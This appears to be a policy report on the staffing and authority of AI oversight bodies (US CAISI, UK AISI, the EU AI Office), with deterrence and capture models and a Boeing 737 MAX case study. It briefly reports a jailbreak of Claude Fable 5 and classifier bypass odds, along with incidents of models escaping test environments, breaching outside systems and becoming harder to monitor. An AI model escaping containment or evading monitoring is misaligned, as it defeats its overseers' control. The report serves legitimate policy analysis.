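A Commerce official said that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary and that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop*. The department expected to name a successor in the coming weeks. On 8 November, almost four months later, the center still had no permanent director.

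Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, sent Lutnick a letter asking him to explain the turnover. Khanna wrote in one place that Fall had resigned and in another, citing press reports, that the White House had ousted him. There is fairly strong evidence that the White House removed Burns, but much less that it removed Fall. The department's explanation is plausible but suggests poor planning, because if the department knew from the start that Fall would leave, it had three months to find a replacement.

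Raman, a mechanical engineer and former dean of engineering at Purdue University, took over NIST only three weeks before Fall resigned. An acting director who also runs an agency of thousands of people can keep CAISI's tests going. Recruiting is harder, because senior researchers considering a large pay cut will want to know who their boss will be and whether that person supports their research.

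### Reporting to the White House

CAISI is legally part of the Commerce Department. But in autumn 2026, its officials were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press.

Supporters of the change argue that being closer to the president could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. AISI's history supports their argument, since the backing of successive prime ministers helped it get its own pay scale and faster hiring. With regular access to the White House, CAISI would also be better placed to supply technical evidence for two of Trump's initiatives. In September he asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and the administration has not said how it will check whether they comply. In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according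 to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

Critics fear that the White House could politicise CAISI's findings or tone them down to please the industry. An informal arrangement makes this harder to detect, because it leaves no clear record of who may see a draft or ask for changes. If the White House asked CAISI to remove a paragraph about a dangerous capability, Congress might never know the paragraph had existed.

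The critics have the stronger case as long as CAISI publishes so little. AISI is also close to the head of government, but it regularly publishes research that outside experts can check. A White House that wanted better advice could have the same arrangement with CAISI if CAISI's director had the final say over its technical conclusions and could publish them unless there was a specific security reason not to.

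### Who decided in June 2026

The events of June 2026 are the best test so far of whether CAISI's expertise affects decisions. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order under which developers can voluntarily give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. According to Budd (2026), a Republican senator, the three agencies also decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", and the head of the NSA decides when to share results with developers and researchers.

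Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. One argument for the new arrangement is that the NSA knows far more than CAISI about foreign hackers, but the Treasury has no comparable expertise in testing models.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards, in the second week of June. On 9 June Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, wrote that the team had found a jailbreak within a few hours. The jailbreak produced harmful answers to single questions, and after two more days of work it sometimes made the model carry out several steps of a malicious task, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

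Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so within hours it disabled the models for everyone. On 26 June the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions.

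AISI's discovery may not have prompted the order. The Wall Street Journal reported that a different jailbreak report, from Amazon, had alarmed the department. A person close to the White House told Semafor that Amazon had raised the problem and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had been in touch with the administration. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports the administration's side. Sacks denied that the order had anything to do with Anthropic's earlier disputes with the government and thought the problem would be easy to resolve.

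CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its abilities. But Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence and attributes the decision to a struggle among people with access to the president. They included Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, and several business leaders. Fall later held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, but Bessent and Wiles were the ones who pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access.

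CAISI could have helped determine how much danger the jailbreak added, which was the central question. To answer it usefully, CAISI would have needed to compare what an attacker could do with the jailbroken model and with other models already available, and estimate how quickly Anthropic could fix the problem. Five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) made a similar point in August when they asked how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak or a fixable weakness from a capability that creates unacceptable risk, and which agencies make that judgment.

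Anthropic's remedy also needed expert assessment. The company trained a classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of tested cases, according to Bright Defense's *Claude Fable 5 Restored After U.S. Lifts Export Controls*. If each attempt still had a 1 per cent chance of success and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63). Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic can ban suspicious accounts, so the true risk could be much lower, but finding out would require someone to test the classifier.

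Transformer's account relies partly on anonymous sources, and CAISI's assessment of Fable 5 is not public. The assessment may have supported the order, or CAISI's staff may have shaped the terms for restoring access. CAISI may also have had less to offer than AISI. Anthropic and OpenAI credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities, but CAISI with none, in the documents they published with their new models that summer. Still, there is no sign that the government waited for a technical assessment before acting. More staff at CAISI would probably not have changed that, because nobody had to consult its existing staff.

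### The halt to published evaluations

In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the executive order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to the Wall Street Journal. CAISI was to continue testing models and sharing results inside government.

NIST's publication list shows that CAISI has published several items since the halt, so the Associated Press was too broad when it wrote in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. CAISI assessed two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, GLM-5.2 in July and GLM-5.3 after its release in August. It also published guidance on responding to incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks. But none of the evaluations published since the halt is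 of an American model.

A later report, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), describes a joint evaluation with AISI of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The testers gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 finished once and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. In a second test, with 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

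CAISI and AISI published this report a week after Kimi K3's release, which shows that the two institutes can work quickly together. According to the report, the testers could run only a few evaluations, and the simulated network had no defenders. The testers also measured what Kimi K3 could do when directed, not whether it would stay within limits on its own. In August, other researchers reported that the model had escaped a test environment and reached the open internet.

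Officials can reasonably keep some results secret, because a detailed account of a model's hacking skills might help criminals choose a tool. But CAISI was free to announce that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks, just before Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model. A similar summary about an American model seems unlikely to be more dangerous, because its developer can still fix the safeguards.

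Members of both parties objected to the restrictions. Budd asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research where possible, so that companies and outside researchers could use it. Khanna complained that CAISI's reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although it was supposed to study them under the AI Action Plan. The administration's own April budget request included $5 million for work such as researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models.

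The halt also makes CAISI less attractive to recruits. Researchers build their reputations by publishing, and a scientist who spends two years on secret evaluations of American models will have little to show a university or another employer afterwards. AISI can promise recruits both early access to models and the chance to publish.

### Bills to fund CAISI or write it into law

CAISI exists because successive commerce secretaries have wanted it to, and no law sets out its duties. Members of Congress and the administration have proposed several changes.

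| Proposal | Money for CAISI | Other main changes | Last known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's 2027 budget request | $27 million | 34 new AI posts at NIST | Sent to Congress in April 2026 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | $20 million a year | Writes CAISI into law and orders a study of moving it out of NIST | Passed the House Science Committee in June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million | Moves CAISI out of NIST and has it license private auditors | Discussion draft |
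| EPIC Act | None directly | Creates a foundation to raise private money for NIST | Reintroduced in the current Congress |

IFP divides the $27 million budget request into an $11 million base and a $16 million increase. The House Science Committee splits the increase into $11 million for evaluating American and foreign systems and $5 million for other research and publication. The $11 million for evaluations is separate from the $11 million base.

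H.R. 9363, which the committee passed unanimously, has the broadest support. It would authorise less than the administration asked for, because a House rule prevented a larger sum. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million a year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he proposed an amendment for that amount and withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the exact figure. At a hearing in July, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that CAISI could use more money and said it should be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty".

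None of these bills is known to have gone further than the committee vote. CAISI's budget was still $10 million in November, so none of the proposals had yet brought it more money. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again. Even a bill that passes would only authorise spending, and Congress would have to provide the money separately.

The administration could act sooner by moving funds within NIST, as IFP suggests. But it wants to cut NIST's total budget by more than half, to $854 million. Much of the cut comes from ending one-off projects, but laboratory directors who are losing money will resist giving more to CAISI. The foundation in the EPIC Act could take contributions from industry, so developers might end up paying for part of the agency that tests their models.

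Writing CAISI into law would protect it from a hostile commerce secretary and might reassure recruits who remember the threatened firings of 2025, but it would not require anyone to take CAISI's advice. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, told Transformer that under H.R. 9363 CAISI could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better". The Great American AI Act would go further by making frontier developers have a licensed auditor, though they could still ignore the auditor's recommendations.

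Some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI from Commerce to another department, such as Energy, State or War (formerly Defense), because Commerce exists mainly to promote economic growth. The Energy Department has supercomputers and long experience with classified weapons research. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* would instead keep an enlarged "CAISI+" in Commerce and give it its own high-security computing. If a move to Energy meant most staff needed security clearance, it would exclude many alignment researchers, and even more of the staff's work might stay secret. Commerce is therefore probably still the better home for alignment testing, if Congress also gives CAISI a right to publish.

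## Staffing of the EU AI Office

The EU AI Office enforces a binding law, so its staff have to build cases that can survive a court challenge as well as understand a model's risks. The European Commission could fine a developer with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion up to €1.2 billion for breaking the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The developer could ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine, and would use its own researchers to attack the technical evidence, so the office would need people who could answer them.

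In July 2026 the office had 145 staff, about half of them in the two units that enforce the AI Act. The office took 18 months to find a head for its AI safety unit and about two years to find a lead scientific adviser.

### Powers over general-purpose models

The rules for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained its powers of investigation and enforcement only on 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It exercises these powers through the AI Office. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the main ones.

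| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it |
| 93 | Order a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing access to a model or for giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer. Before ordering a measure under Article 93, it usually holds a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

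Under Article 92, the office can evaluate a model if it lacks the information to judge compliance or needs to investigate a systemic risk. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers from the most capable models, such as cyberattacks or a loss of human control. Developers of these models must assess and reduce such risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. A 2026 amendment postponed the act's rules for high-risk AI systems, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the delay does not directly affect Articles 91 to 93.

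On paper, these powers close much of the access gap and the authority gap that limit AISI and CAISI, but their usefulness depends on the staff who apply them. For example, the office can fine a developer for an incomplete answer only if someone on staff recognizes that the answer is incomplete.

### Hiring since 2024

The European Commission established the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025). In June 2024 the Commission planned a staff of 140 for the office, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Why work at the EU AI Office?* (2024). Sixty of them already worked for the Commission, which hoped to hire the other 80 by the end of 2025. Recruitment rounds in March and July 2024 brought in 27 technology specialists.

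| Date | Staff | Plan at the time |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 60 | 140 by the end of 2025 |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | 35 more by the end of 2025 |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | Further recruitment in 2027 |
| July 2026 | 145 | 38 more, if the 2027 budget allows |

The AI Office may have missed its original staffing target by only a few months. It fell further behind its autumn 2025 plan to reach about 160 staff by the end of the year, and was still about 15 short seven months after that deadline.

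Some of the early recruits were impressive. Transformer reported that the safety unit's first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND, and that others came from Google and AISI. But the office had to find such people among EU citizens, for far less pay than a developer would offer, and under informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European technology think tank, told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent was very small, and that sought-after specialists tended to choose the United States or cities such as London and Paris over Brussels.

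### The two senior vacancies

The AI safety unit evaluates the most capable models, but it had no permanent head from the office's launch in June 2024 until December 2025. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reported that the new head had two decades of experience in digital policy. That experience helps in getting a decision through the Commission, but the appointment made the search for a senior scientist more urgent.

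The lead scientific adviser is supposed to oversee the office's scientific approach to general-purpose AI, particularly testing and evaluation. The Commission first looked for one among its existing staff, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel argued in 2024 that the Commission was very unlikely to find a suitable person there. They pointed out that Britain and the United States had hired researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI, and warned that without a respected scientist the office would struggle to attract others.

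The Commission accepted outside applications for the post of lead scientific adviser until December 2024. Euronews (2025) reported that the post was still empty the following May, despite dozens of applications. Independent experts were then drafting the code of practice, the Commission's main technical guidance on how developers can comply with the AI Act, and had already missed their 2 May deadline. The Commission oversaw this work without a lead scientific adviser or a head of AI safety.

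Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, became the AI Office's Lead Scientific Advisor in summer 2026, shortly before enforcement began. According to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*, he works on the verification and control of stochastic systems, whose behaviour is partly random. Researchers in this field try to prove that a machine will stay within set limits. This work is good preparation for spotting weak safety arguments, but it differs from training frontier models, which are too large for most such proofs. The Commission eventually chose an outside scientist, as Petropoulos and Reddel had wanted, but not one known for work at a frontier developer.

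### What the June 2026 figures cover

Prompted by revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, the Polish MEP Piotr Müller asked the Commission how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, replied in June that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

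"Technical background" could describe an engineer who spent ten years protecting a bank's network or one who has trained large language models. The network engineer could judge whether a developer protects its models from theft, and might be good at testing a model's hacking skills. Judging whether training has hidden a model's misaligned behaviour takes different experience. Virkkunen did not say in her answer how many staff had worked at a frontier developer, run alignment evaluations or trained a large model. "Most" of 40 could also mean as few as 21.

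A few weeks later, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported slightly different figures from a Commission official: 145 staff in six teams, with 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counted 71 staff across the two enforcement units. The small differences could reflect departures or different ways of counting temporary staff.

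The other half of the office consists of four units that work on robotics research, innovation policy, AI for social purposes, and health, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page. Even the compliance unit can't devote all its time to frontier developers, because it also handles prohibited uses of AI and helps national authorities apply the act.

If 20 of the 38 people in the safety unit are technical specialists, and they divide their time evenly among cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation, loss of control and general evaluation methods, each subject has the equivalent of four specialists. That is about the same as CAISI has and a third of what AISI has, but the AI Office also has to turn its findings into legal decisions.

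### The posts planned for 2027

In summer 2026, the European Commission advertised roughly 40 contract posts for the two enforcement units. These are probably mostly the same posts as the 38 it had requested in the 2027 budget. The call covers technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, and sets no quota for each. If the Commission split the posts evenly, it would gain only about ten technology specialists.

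The Commission divides technology specialists into ten sub-profiles, several of which match what the office lacks. One covers large-scale training of language models, and another covers alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and safeguard testing. Others are for project managers, social scientists and forecasters. The recruits' main tasks would include running evaluations and joining lawyers in "case teams" that investigate possible breaches.

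Mixed case teams are sensible because a lawyer may not see why a safety test is weak, and a machine learning researcher may not know what evidence a court will accept. The Commission treats experience of supervision or enforcement as an asset for technology specialists but does not require it, so it can hire them directly from research.

If all 38 posts remain after the budget negotiations and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 110 people. In December 2024, the German MEP Axel Voss called for at least 200.

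### Borrowing outside expertise

The scientific panel is the office's largest source of outside advice. The European Commission (2025) set the panel's size at 60 in its call for members, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It appointed the members in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They serve in a personal capacity for renewable terms of 24 months.

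According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, selection took account of expertise, gender balance and nationality, with at most three people from any country. Members need not be EU citizens, and 13 of the 60 come from outside the EU, including from Canada, the United States, Britain and China. The panel can therefore include people whom the office could not employ. They include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both used to work at OpenAI.

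The AI Act requires members of the scientific panel to be independent of AI providers. They sign declarations of confidentiality and commitment, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. Most members work in universities. Independence is harder to define for people from specialist testing organisations, because these organisations often depend on developers for access to models. One member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested unreleased models for OpenAI and Anthropic with the companies' agreement. Disclosing such connections is probably a better safeguard than excluding everyone who has them, as it is with an agency's own staff.

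Alessandro Abate, who works for the AI Office, is still on the Commission's list of panel members, which was last updated in November. If the list is still accurate, he sits on a panel that is supposed to advise his employer independently.

The panel can issue a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The alert must name the provider and give reasons. An alert lets the Commission use its investigative powers but does not require it to. If the panel needs information from a developer for its work, it can also ask the Commission to demand it.

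If each of the panel's 60 experts gave two days a month, they would provide 120 days of work a month, or only about six full-time jobs. They can tell the office which questions to ask and where an argument is weak, but they have little time to read thousands of transcripts.

For longer tasks, Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to evaluate a model on its behalf. A specialist who would never move to Brussels could spend a few weeks on one case, backed by a legal right of access to the model. The office's staff would still have to choose the expert, define the task and defend the results.

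The Commission also buys technical help. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of assistance with AI safety, in six lots. Five covered particular risks, including loss of control and cyberattacks, and the sixth covered software for testing AI agents. If a specialist's work costs €200,000 a year, €9 million would buy 45 years of it. Contractors could build tests that the office reuses, which suits a regulator with few engineers. But few organisations can do this work, and many of them want to keep good relations with developers.

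ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also helps the AI Office. By 10 September it had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, according to Cornelißen. Because its expertise is in cybersecurity, its tests may show how well a model can hack but little about why the model sometimes acts against instructions.

### Is this enough?

The Commission argues that most of its safety staff are technically trained, that the panel and ENISA add to their knowledge, and that developers can no longer refuse its requests. It has also requested 38 more staff in its budget proposal to "efficiently exercise the new enforcement tasks", in effect admitting that it has too few now.

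Critics disagree about the size of the shortage. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger AI risk management, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement. That is half the Commission's combined figure for the two units and close to the size of either one, so Touzet probably used a narrower definition of enforcement staff. According to Lawfare, the European think tank Pour Demain found the projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

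A second criticism is that the act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. Pour Demain and two other organisations made this complaint in a November 2026 letter to EU leaders, supported by two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The organisations wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power for itself.

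This is the stronger criticism, because extra staff who only read developers' reports would not solve the problem. Staff numbers still matter once the office opens a case. Suppose investigating one developer takes a team of 12 for a year, with six technical specialists, four lawyers and two coordinators. Two investigations at once would occupy a third of the 72 enforcement staff and 12 of perhaps 20 technical specialists in the safety unit. The office could manage that, but a third serious incident would force it to take people off routine supervision.

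Touzet proposes that the AI Office concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. This seems right for the next year or two. The Office can leave a small developer's missing copyright summary until it has hired more staff, but a poor risk assessment at OpenAI may need attention sooner.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The office used its new powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, thought the office had "done its homework".

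Virkkunen described the Commission's requests to AI developers in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models had to describe how they prevented theft of their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. The Commission did not write to every provider, because it was already in close contact with some.

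The AI Office faced a harder challenge when OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside organisations' systems during testing. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post.

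The Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic in October after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). This is a modest sign of competence, since the office's staff had evidently read the documents and found gaps in them.

The panel also held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents and whether newer models are becoming harder to monitor. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms that panel members then supplied questions for the requests to both companies. The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. By late November it had also asked about reports that new models were harder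 to monitor, according to Uuk. On 23 November, though, the panel was still settling the scope of its initial work on evaluations and the main risks.

Assessing the answers will take more expertise than writing the questions. A company could in good faith give the AI Office an incomplete list of incidents, as Anthropic did when it first counted its own. The office's specialists would therefore need to ask how the company had searched and whether they could examine a sample themselves.

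The act's exemption for research activities is also a legal obstacle, because both companies' models were in testing when they broke out. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes doubt about whether the act covers the incidents. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission may be able to argue that the companies failed to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers making that argument would need technical staff to show what a competent risk assessment should have caught.

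Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson, however, said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92, an order to a developer or a fine.

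Four months is too soon to expect a fine. The office has shown that it can ask informed questions, but it has not yet shown that it can test a frontier model itself or defend its findings against a developer's experts. If the Commission opens both investigations this winter, the existing staff will have to start them, because the new posts won't open until 2027 and the recruits will need time to learn the work.

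## How a shortage of experts changes oversight

The EU AI Office can fine a developer for poor safety work, but the threat changes the developer's behaviour only if the office's staff can tell poor work from good. AISI and CAISI need the same skill, since criticising good and bad work alike gives a developer no reason to improve.

### What expertise buys

Say that a developer saves an amount *g* by skimping on safety work, perhaps by running fewer tests before release. A regulator's staff review the work, and the developer pays a penalty *F* if they flag it. They flag skimped work with probability *p*₁ and sound work with probability *p*₀. On average the developer ends up with *g* − *p*₁*F* if it skimps and −*p*₀*F* if it doesn't, so skimping stops paying when

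(*p*₁ − *p*₀)*F* ≥ *g*.

If skimping saves 20 and the penalty is 100, the two probabilities must differ by at least 0.2.

| Reviewer | *p*₁ | *p*₀ | (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*F* | Developer's gain from skimping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags half of everything | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 20 |
| Weak | 0.40 | 0.30 | 10 | 10 |
| Very cautious about accusing anyone | 0.15 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Skilled | 0.60 | 0.10 | 50 | −30 |

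A reviewer who flags half of all work, whether good or bad, looks strict but does not deter bad work. The developer expects to pay 50 in penalties either way, so it may as well save the 20 that good work would cost. Raising the penalty to 1,000 would not help, because the expected penalty would rise equally for good and bad work.

A larger penalty can still deter skimping when the reviewer is weak but has some skill, though careful companies then pay for the reviewer's mistakes. With the weak reviewer in the table, the penalty must be 200, and a careful developer would expect to lose 60. With the skilled reviewer, a penalty of 40 is enough, and a careful developer would expect to lose 4. A regulator that often punishes sound work will also lose cases in court and will probably lose the support of politicians.

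The number of staff matters as well as their skill. If an agency can examine only a share *r* of models, and developers can't predict which, the left side of the condition becomes *r*(*p*₁ − *p*₀)*F*. If a skilled team examines one model in three, the left side is 16.7, so developers again gain by skimping unless the penalty rises to 120. If the team rushed through every model and did no better than the weak reviewer, the left side would be only 10. On these figures, a small agency should examine a few models thoroughly and keep its choice secret.

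The model assumes that developers skimp deliberately. A developer may also run a poor test believing it is a good one, and no penalty can deter a mistake that nobody at the company has noticed. A skilled reviewer can still point out the mistake, as AISI's testers did with OpenAI's biological safeguards.

### McCarty's model of a complex industry

In practice, *p*₁ and *p*₀ depend partly on how much the industry lets a regulator learn. Nolan McCarty, a political scientist at Princeton, models this dependence in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017). He took up the subject after the 2008 financial crisis, when some reformers wanted to break up the banks, opponents wanted to leave them alone, and a middle group wanted stronger agencies to supervise them. In *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (2013), McCarty observed that the middle group appeared to have won. Its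 approach depends on agencies being able to understand what they supervise.

In the model, a legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm. Only the firm knows much about what effects different policies would have, and the agency can learn about these effects only by monitoring the firm's efforts to regulate itself. The firm chooses how much to invest in self-regulation knowing that the agency will learn from it.

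McCarty's main result is that regulation moves closer to what the firm wants as the subject becomes more complex. A simpler sketch, which is not McCarty's own mathematics, shows how this can happen without bribery or lobbying. Let 0 stand for the firm's present practice and 10 for the strictness the agency would like. The agency knows how present practice works out. If it orders something *d* steps stricter, the result becomes uncertain, with a variance of *cd*², where *c* measures complexity. An agency that dislikes both uncertainty and falling short of its goal will minimise

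(10 − *d*)² + *cd*²,

which gives *d* = 10/(1 + *c*). When *c* is 0, the agency gets the full 10. When *c* is 1 it settles for 5, and when *c* is 4 it settles for 2. It stays close to the firm's practice because it can't predict what a stricter rule would do. Experts who could predict this would lower *c* and let the agency ask for more.

A second result is that the firm invests less in self-regulation when the agency's goals differ from its own, because it fears that the agency will use what it learns against it. For example, a developer could spend 20 on a monitoring system that prevents accidents that would cost it 30. If officials could also learn from the system how to write a rule that costs the developer 15, building it would leave the developer 5 worse off. A strict agency without its own expertise could therefore have less safety work to learn from.

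The model probably overstates how dependent AI regulators are. McCarty's agency has no source of knowledge besides the industry, whereas AISI builds its own tests and academics study released models. Developers also compete, and one company's safety research can expose another's weaknesses. The model assumes that the firm understands the consequences of its choices. This fits banking better than alignment, where the developer may be nearly as uncertain as the official. Nobody has measured *c* for frontier AI, so the theory gives the direction of the bias but not its size. Moss and Carpenter, who edited the volume containing McCarty's earlier chapter, stress that capture is "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional", so a regulator can depend on industry in one area and stay independent in another.

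### Taking the developer's word, or checking its paperwork

A regulator with too few experts has to ration their time. The easiest way is to accept developers' own assessments. This can be reasonable, since the developer knows its model best and may face a penalty for lying. But the developer also chooses which tests to run and which to report, and an untrained reader will seldom notice what is missing. For example, such a reader would probably have accepted Anthropic's survey of 16 staff as adequate evidence about Claude Opus 4.6.

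Checking paperwork takes a little more effort. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 makes large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. An official who has never trained a model can confirm that a framework exists and covers the required subjects, but a careless developer can write a framework that passes this check. If 10 per cent of careless developers and 5 per cent of careful ones failed it, the penalty in the earlier example would have to be 400, four times its assumed size, to deter skimping.

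Paperwork is more useful after something goes wrong, when investigators can compare what the company claimed to be doing with what it did.

### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

Some regulators let a company's own employees do part of the examination. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long certified aircraft this way because it can't employ enough engineers to check every component. Its acting head, Dan Elwell, told the Senate in March 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. About 1,500 Boeing employees, still paid by Boeing, belonged to the unit that acted for the FAA. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw the unit.

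Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6.

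The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about the 2016 change, but that key certification engineers said they did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the FAA's "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and limited involvement left it unable to assess independently how Boeing proposed to certify the software. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested how pilots would react if MCAS misfired, but without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off.

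The House transportation committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, as well as "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee published, 39 per cent of the responding employees who acted for the FAA perceived potential undue pressure. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial.

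Although some investigators criticized delegation, an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound and that the FAA should improve it, not abandon it. Commercial flying had become very safe under delegation, which supports the committee's view. Congress also kept the system, but in December 2020 it passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems, gives the FAA a say in which of their employees may act on the FAA's behalf, and forbids managers to interfere with those employees.

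The FAA had full legal power to refuse approval, and some of the information it needed had reached its own flight-test staff. But it lacked enough people who understood the whole system and could see that one sensor now had too much influence over the aircraft. More engineers would not have fixed everything, because Boeing withheld some of what they needed to know. A regulator can safely delegate routine checks only if its own staff can tell which checks are routine.

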